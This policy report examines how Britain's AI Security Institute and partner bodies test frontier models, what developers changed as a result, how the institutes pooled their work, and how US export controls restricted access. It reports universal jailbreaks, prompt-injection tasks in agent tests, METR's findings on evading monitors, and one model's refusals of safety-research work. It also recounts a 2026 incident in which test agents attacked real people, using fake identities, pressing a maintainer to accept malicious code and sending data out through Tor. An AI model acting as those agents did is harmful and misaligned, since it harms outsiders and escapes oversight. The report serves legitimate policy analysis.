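Some of the projects would be much easier for a company to adopt than others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They hope it will make training results more predictable, and will also test whether a related change speeds up training. If it does, developers will have a commercial reason to use it, as they did with RLHF. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is working on "Scientist AI", in which one part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is trained to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. Companies that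 make their money from increasingly independent AI agents may be reluctant to build such a system, even if it is safer.

AISI announced the grants only in 2026, so it is too early to expect much uptake. The project's documented output so far is the grants themselves. AISI had promised to open another round of applications in the summer of 2026, but the project's future is now uncertain because AISI said by August that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

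Company funding could help good ideas reach developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have already shown interest in the work. It could also give them influence over a public programme, which is close to Chatham House's worry that large technology firms could capture a joint institution. AISI could make the funding more useful by asking these companies to try the most promising methods on their own models and publish the results. A company could still reject a method, but it would have to explain why, and outsiders would have a dated record of any change it made.

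## What has government testing changed in frontier models?

Government testing has had a clearer effect on frontier developers than shared computers or research grants. OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened safeguards after government testers broke them. The best-documented cases involve the UK's AISI, set up in November 2023. AISI is a national body, so its record shows what one middle power can do without pooling research infrastructure.

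### Money, staff and legal powers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) allots AISI £240 million for the four years from April 2026, or about £60 million a year. A CERN for AI would cost more than a hundred times as much. AISI has a technical staff of just over 100, has tested more than 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

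AISI describes its computing resources as "substantial" but gives no figure. The amount matters because AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, as AISI reported in 2026. An institute short of chips could therefore underestimate what a model would do for a well-funded attacker.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. AISI also cannot order a company to fix a flaw or delay a launch, so it depends on developers' goodwill at every stage.

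### From agreement to publication

Testing a model before release depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements with both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI also has to choose which systems to test, and in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models then available.

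OpenAI gave AISI much deeper access to its models in 2025 than ordinary customers get, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which are separate AI models that check for dangerous content. Ordinary customers face all of a model's safeguards and may lose their accounts after repeated attacks, but OpenAI turned off account bans and some safeguards so that AISI could test the others individually.

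*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version, then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see how Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content, scored each attempt, so they could tell which changes brought an attack closer to success.

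AISI measures a model's hacking ability with the developer's filters off, to find out the most the model can do. It puts an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and gives it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. To test safeguards, experts leave some or all of the filters on and look for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's defences that work for many forbidden requests. AISI has also automated part of this search.

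AISI built its own testing software, Inspect, and made it open source in April 2024. Inspect can give a model tasks and tools, run long exchanges with it, and use a second model to grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other computers, and a program for analysing records of what agents did. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Sharing software is a cheap form of pooling, since any institute can download Inspect, and two institutes that use it can more easily repeat each other's tests. Institutes still have to persuade developers to let them test unreleased models.

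When AISI finds a flaw, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it, and AISI then attacks the system again. In 2025 AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week during this process, and OpenAI built test configurations in response to AISI's results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical periods. Both companies prefer ongoing work to a single test before launch. Anthropic found that outside testers who get to know a system well can find more complicated flaws.

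Publication is the least complete step. An early article in the business magazine Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 models, which it did not name, and had published only two detailed evaluations. AISI has since published more results for named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It has good reason to keep a weakness secret until the developer fixes it, but after that, secrecy mainly makes it harder for the public to judge whether testing works.

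### What the developers changed

The fullest account covers May to August 2025, when AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It had found universal jailbreaks that defeated the monitors, and product settings that let harmful material pass unchecked.

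OpenAI corrected the settings, retrained some of its classifiers and fixed faults in how it enforced its policies. It also used AISI's jailbreaks as a standard test for improvements to the monitors. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks late in the testing, but these took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

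That summer, CAISI also found a way for an attacker to take over the computer systems ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic says AISI and CAISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic then patched a weakness that let hidden instructions mislead the classifiers, and improved their ability to recognise disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak exposed a more general problem, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard design instead of blocking that particular attack. This is the best example of government testers changing how a developer builds its defences, but Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" without saying which country's testers found what, so AISI's share of the credit is unknown.

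The effects of tests in 2026 were less clear. AISI found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited hacking material in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Outsiders therefore do not know how much the update helped.

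AISI then found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release. OpenAI launched the model in July 2026, although AISI expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

That decision may have been defensible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Sol, the strongest version, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI also used several layers of defence, so an attacker who got past one would still face others. But the case shows that while AISI can tell a developer its defences are likely to fail again, the developer decides whether they are good enough to launch.

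AISI also tests how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, though a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related work. These tests could eventually influence how developers train their models, but the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic have described concern misuse and hacking.

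Safeguards seem to be improving in places. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one's safeguards took experts about 40 times as much effort to break. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and some models were much better protected than others. AISI's testing may have contributed to the improvement, but so may the companies' wish to avoid a scandal.

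### What nobody outside can tell

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with a reason to make the partnership look successful. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and each chose which findings to describe. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, also refers to "concrete security improvements", but it takes its evidence from the companies' posts. The UK government says AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems, which is plausible, but it gives no new example.

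The science department's annual report also gives little evidence of what testing has changed. In reviewing its performance, DSIT counts the models AISI has tested, AISI's technical staff and its access agreements, and mentions the Trends Report. It does not describe a safeguard that a company changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the annual report for the broader claim that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. That figure counts vulnerabilities found, some of which may remain.

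Nobody has published the share of AISI's findings that developers ignored. OpenAI says "some" of the vulnerability reports led to engineering fixes, others to changes in enforcement and others to extra training, but it does not say whether every report led to a change. Neither company's account mentions delaying a release because of AISI, although a company might keep such a delay private.

It is even harder to say what developers would have found alone. OpenAI spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in 2025, in addition to its work with AISI. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic pays members of the public for reports of flaws. Developers would probably have made some of AISI's discoveries in one of these ways, though perhaps after launch.

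AISI's special access also complicates the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that criminals would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures, because they cannot read the monitors' reasoning or avoid account bans. The number of flaws AISI found therefore does not directly measure how much danger it prevented, though repairing even the hard-to-find ones was worthwhile, since someone might have found them eventually.

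The 2025 cases pass the first question in the test of leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic changed named safeguards. They probably pass the second in part, because AISI found attacks on systems the companies were already testing heavily, and OpenAI says outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss. They fail the third because either company could have refused to take part.

OpenAI and Anthropic already wanted their filters to work, so AISI mainly had to show them where the filters failed. AISI has not been shown to have persuaded a company to do something the company disliked, such as giving up revenue or letting a competitor launch first. AISI could make its influence easier to judge by publishing a list of its findings after a delay, with the dates of each report and repair and whether the developer already knew about the problem.

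### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own safety practices failed in the summer of 2026, when it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

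AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also asked for the developers' hacking filters to be turned off. It had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so that mistake does not fully explain what happened.

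AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They shut down all the runs within an hour. But the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. It has since begun adding real-time monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

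The incident damages AISI's credibility where it most needs to be trusted, because a developer that lends AISI a model without its filters relies on AISI to contain it. AISI also advises companies on good technical practice, and they could fairly ask why it left dangerous agents unwatched on the open internet. It planned to have METR, an American non-profit, review the incident independently, which is the sort of outside scrutiny it asks developers to accept.

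On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar failures in their own hacking tests, so they were in a weak position to condemn AISI. AISI discovered the problem itself, told the people affected and published an unusually frank account. It also turned the incident into a new test, and reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The incident did not stop AISI's work, and it gave developers evidence about a risk that had been largely theoretical.

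### Could METR do the same job?

Private evaluators have also gained deep access to frontier developers. Anthropic gave METR special access for the study of AI-assisted research that METR published in October 2026. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's hacking-test incidents, initially for eight weeks, and said METR could have as much time as it considered necessary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a wider study in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic let METR examine whether AI models could begin operating inside the companies without permission. METR concluded that they could do so on a small scale at all four.

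METR's work can also lead to fixes. One of its researchers attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched by the time METR (2026) described the exercise. AISI also tests companies' internal monitors, so the two organisations increasingly do the same kind of work.

Money isn't a decisive advantage for the state either. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is similar to AISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, but METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

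A government institute's clearest advantage is its connection to the security services. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers might operate. A non-profit can hire biologists and hackers, but it normally cannot read secret intelligence about which groups are trying to build a weapon or what help they still need. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so a finding about a new model can quickly reach the people who defend public services.

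It is hard to tell how much this advantage has affected the results. Skilled private testers might also have found the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. Findings that relied on secret intelligence would probably stay secret, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that there were none. CAISI can also offer American developers similar expertise, backed by their home government's intelligence services. A developer that already works with CAISI and METR may therefore find a third opinion from AISI useful but not essential.

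METR has another advantage over AISI, because a US restriction on foreign testers would not apply to it. AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House. Partly for this reason, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on testing before release. They suggest that AISI support British companies that test AI, help make Inspect the industry standard, and research ways to verify what developers and AI agents are doing.

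These would be sensible uses of AISI's expertise, but they would not fully replace early access, which lets a company fix a flaw before anyone is exposed to it.

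## What does a network of institutes add to a single good one?

AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network is the closest thing middle powers have to pooled testing capacity, although it includes the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

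### A forum without a budget

The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) calls it "a forum" and lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and help for countries with less experience. The members planned to share research results and the findings of their own tests only "as appropriate". The statement provides no common budget or authority over companies, so each institute relies on its own government for money and legal powers.

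Shortly before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose urgent work that they could do better together than alone. It particularly suggested seeking agreement on companies' frameworks for managing severe risks, which would have brought the network close to developers' own decisions. Members have instead worked mostly on measurement methods.

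The members adopted the present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became the network's coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping the word "safety" made little practical difference, since the joint tests had been about methods from the start. The narrower remit may make it easier for the United States to stay in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

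### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint tests, most recently in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later test as of October 2026.

| Test | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Singapore, the UK and the US |
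| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Singapore, Japan and Australia; the UK for hacking |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, both open and closed | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking ability | Singapore, France and South Korea; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore's was 89.9 per cent, the UK's 94.8 and the United States' 96.4, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). When the teams compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and had extracted its final answers differently. After they corrected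 this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The reading-comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team got the highest score because it had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The teams had in effect measured different things, since a model's ordinary performance can be well below its best, but nobody had made a mistake this time. A single institute could have published any of these scores without realising how much the result depended on its own choices.

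The second test showed that translating a question can change what it measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian standards noticed that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

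On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually a little safer in English than in other languages. A third AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with human graders more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, reaching 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader accepted it. An institute that relied on automatic grading would therefore have made some models look safer than they were, by different amounts in different languages.

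Testing agents was harder still. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of agents on 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The two models passed an average of 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks.

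Those figures may be less alarming than they look, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. A low score might mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. Seah and colleagues recommend separate scores for different kinds of task. They also found that AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

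In the hacking part of the third test, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of tasks mattered most. Ten attempts at each task gave hardly more certainty than five, and agents gained little from a budget of more than a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). In 2026, however, AISI reported that larger budgets let agents solve harder tasks, so joint guidance on testing can go out of date almost as quickly as the models.

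### Who does the work, and who notices

The network gave its members knowledge, especially of languages and local law, that a single institute would have struggled to assemble. The members did not share the technical work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues classified each member's role and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Canada has no recorded runs in any of the three tests.

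Adan and colleagues think this division can leave members dependent on others, and recommend that each get direct access to the models and lead part of a test. They acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen their roles. Pooling is also meant to allow some specialisation, since institutes gain little from it if each one does everything. But an institute that has never run a test will find it hard to repeat one when a new model comes out, or to check a result it doubts.

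No developer is known to have changed a safeguard because of a joint test, and the tests were not designed to make one do so. The first two relied on open-weight models, which the institutes could use without permission, and none of the three tests is known to have included an unreleased model. Vij and colleagues list lessons for developers but do not reveal whether Mistral's model or Google's had the weaker safeguards. Anonymizing the results kept attention on the methods and may have made it easier for governments to take part. But it also spared both companies an embarrassing comparison, and that comparison was probably the test's best chance of influencing them.

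### The guidance of July 2026

The network's first guidance document appeared on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The voluntary guidance is for independent testers working for governments and businesses. Much of it covers problems that members had encountered in the joint tests.

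*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model in the same way. Whether to give every model the same instructions depends on the purpose of the test. A tester comparing instructions should keep everything else constant, while one who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the instructions to each model. Testers should adapt the instructions using one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Otherwise, the instructions may suit only the questions used to develop them.

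Testers should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the exact version of the code, and keep complete logs. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions. With records like these, the three institutes in the first test could have worked out much faster why their results differed. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as a quirk of the tester's software.

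However, the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Leaving out red-teaming matters most for leverage, because attacks on safeguards led to the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic that AISI can point to. Members intend to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

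Members have not settled how much testers should publish. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among the questions left unresolved in San Diego. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help an attacker or let developers train their models on the test. This rule is sensible, but its exceptions cover much of what another government would most like to know.

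### What the saving buys

Sharing tests can save a lot of money. Suppose ten institutes each need ten test suites, covering subjects such as hacking, biological weapons and fraud, and each suite costs £5 million to build. If every institute builds its own, the total is:

10 institutes × 10 suites × £5 million = £500 million

If each institute builds one suite and shares it with the others, the total is:

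10 suites × £5 million = £50 million

Each institute still has all ten suites but pays £5 million instead of £50 million. In practice, the saving would be slightly smaller because the first joint test showed the value of having a second team repeat the work. If that cost £500,000 per suite, it would add £5 million across the network. Sharing also means that if the questions leaked and developers trained their models on them, all ten institutes would lose a reliable test at once.

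Suppose that Larkfield, the invented American developer, is about to release a new model and has agreed to let one of the ten institutes test it. The other nine have excellent tests but cannot run them until the model goes on sale. Saving £445 million has not given them earlier access, because Larkfield still decides who may test. If it ended its one agreement, none of the ten institutes could test the model before release.

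The nine could ask the tenth to run their tests for them, as Singapore did for Kenya. They would then benefit from its access, provided Larkfield allowed it to share the results. The best argument that pooling could improve access is that the network could offer Larkfield one joint test in place of ten separate ones, which would take less of its staff's time and put fewer copies of the model at risk. This would make it easier for Larkfield to agree, but Larkfield could still refuse, and its home government could still object. AISI lost early access for 17 days even though it belonged to the same network as the United States.

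### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. On 13 October 2026 it renewed its 2024 partnership with Canada. The two countries will work on common security standards and hold regular exchanges about new capabilities, risks and testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

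The partnership is less definite about testing, where Britain and Canada are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These could be the most useful part for Canada, whose staff might learn to run difficult tests by working alongside a team with early access to models. AISI would need developers' consent to let Canadians work on an unreleased model, and the announcement does not mention any. The two governments ask nothing of developers in it, so the partnership gives neither country more leverage over them.

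The agreement with Norway is more tentative. Ministers signed a nonbinding letter of intent in Oslo on 12 November, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), and they hope to follow it with a memorandum setting out what they will do. AI Norway, a government centre that promotes responsible use of AI, will seek closer cooperation with AISI on testing models and assessing risks. The two countries will also explore joint work on computing, cybersecurity and defence. Norway is not in the network and was not part of the joint tests, so the agreement could extend AISI's expertise to a new country.

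### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) is more ambitious because companies signed it too. Nine countries and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

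Anthropic and OpenAI are the most important signatories. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing, as are the United States, China and the EU. Only four of the network's ten members signed. If Anthropic or OpenAI delayed a model to keep a promise made in Paris, it could lose customers to Google, which has made no such promise.

The declaration was less than a month old in early December, and no developer was known to have changed a practice because of it. Every promise therefore fails the first question in the test of leverage for now. They differ more on the other two questions:

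| Promise | Would it have happened anyway? | Would it survive a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: build a common framework for testing models and managing risks | Partly, since the network and developers already have their own | No, because developers need not adopt it |
| Everyone: publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Partly, since AISI and developers already publish some | Yes for models on sale, no for unreleased ones |
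| Everyone: comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent testing | Yes, where the law already requires it | Only where a law backs the standard |
| Governments: recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Unclear | A law could, but they have not promised to pass one |
| Developers: disclose capabilities, limits and risks, and support independent testing where appropriate | Largely, since Anthropic and OpenAI already do both | No |
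| Developers: be able to shut down models they control, including in training and internal use | Probably in part, for their own protection | No |
| Developers: acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards | Yes, since it requires no action | No |
| Developers: set up clear internal responsibilities with independent oversight | Partly | No |
| Everyone: share information and warnings about serious incidents | Partly, since some companies already publish accounts | No, unless a law requires it |
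| Governments: give whistleblowers confidential channels | Perhaps not | Yes for a company's refusal, less clearly for its home government's |

In the declaration, developers promise to support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep its promise by carrying on as before. They also promise to comply with national standards, but the declaration does not specify which country's standards apply. For an American developer they may be American standards, and the United States did not sign.

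The promise on incidents could change what developers report, because it covers early signs of serious harm, such as near misses, as well as the harm itself. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting, and will explore whether a joint mechanism would help.

Promises are more robust when governments can keep them by themselves. Canada does not need OpenAI's permission to open a confidential channel for OpenAI's staff, or to publish its own tests of a model that anyone can buy. A worried employee in San Francisco might learn little from the published tests but could use the channel. But Canada could not easily protect that employee from retaliation in the United States, so the channel would be most useful to people working in the countries that signed.

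### States with no access of their own

Sharing findings is worthwhile even if it never influences a developer. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Liz Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, after it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are unlikely to get early access to a frontier model. If AISI warned them that a new model could break into a common type of software, they could update their hospitals' and banks' systems before criminals used the model. They would also have a source of information besides the company selling it.

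The joint tests offer these states more modest help. A Kenyan ministry that wants to use a chatbot in Kiswahili now has evidence that safeguards in that language vary widely between models, and that AI models used to grade agents are especially unreliable in it. The ministry can therefore ask a supplier for results that Kiswahili speakers have checked. A large institute in London could have paid for the same research, but it would have had less reason to do so.

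How much a warning helps depends on its detail and timing. The public version of a finding may not name the affected software, while the full version may go only to close allies. Canada can receive sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, but Norway, Japan and Kenya are outside that alliance. A warning helps much less if it arrives after the model has gone on sale. The network could agree in advance who would receive an urgent finding and how soon. This would cost little and would not require every member to run its own tests on the model.

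Shared findings would put more pressure on developers if several governments agreed not to buy a model that failed a common test. Nothing in the network's guidance, Britain's two agreements or the Paris Declaration commits them to do that.

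## Can the United States cut off access to the models?

The US government can cut off foreign access to American frontier models, and it did so twice in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its two newest models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. Washington lifted both restrictions within weeks.

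### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards because it is for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them find and fix security flaws. AISI and the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

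On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost a tool they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

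The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called this a serious danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

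The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. At the G7 summit that week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against depending on a single provider. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the restrictions.

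Anthropic's own negotiations seem to have ended the ban. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised US agencies earlier access to its most important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

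On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

In this episode, the US government met the test of leverage. Anthropic changed a named safeguard, which it probably would not have done that month without the order because it thought the flaw was minor, and it could not simply refuse. AISI had spent weeks testing the same safeguards, but that gave Britain no say in whether Fable 5 stayed on sale.

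### The law behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

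It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule fits model weights fairly well, so it could apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a prompt and get an answer, much as with other cloud services, which the department has traditionally not treated as exports.

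The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy a model from its outputs. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the rules already tolerate a similar risk. They let companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. But he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

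One company sued the US government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Even if the government's legal case was weak, that did little to help foreign users, because Anthropic had to obey immediately and a court would have needed time to decide. A government that relies on American models should therefore plan for an unlawful order that stays in effect for several weeks.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

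The US government got OpenAI to restrict access to a model by asking. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

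CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, then did more testing, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. An unnamed source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The official was relying on an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) tells agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise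 compulsory licensing.

The government may have more control than the order implies. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval to give organisations early access to their cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House again said participation was voluntary.

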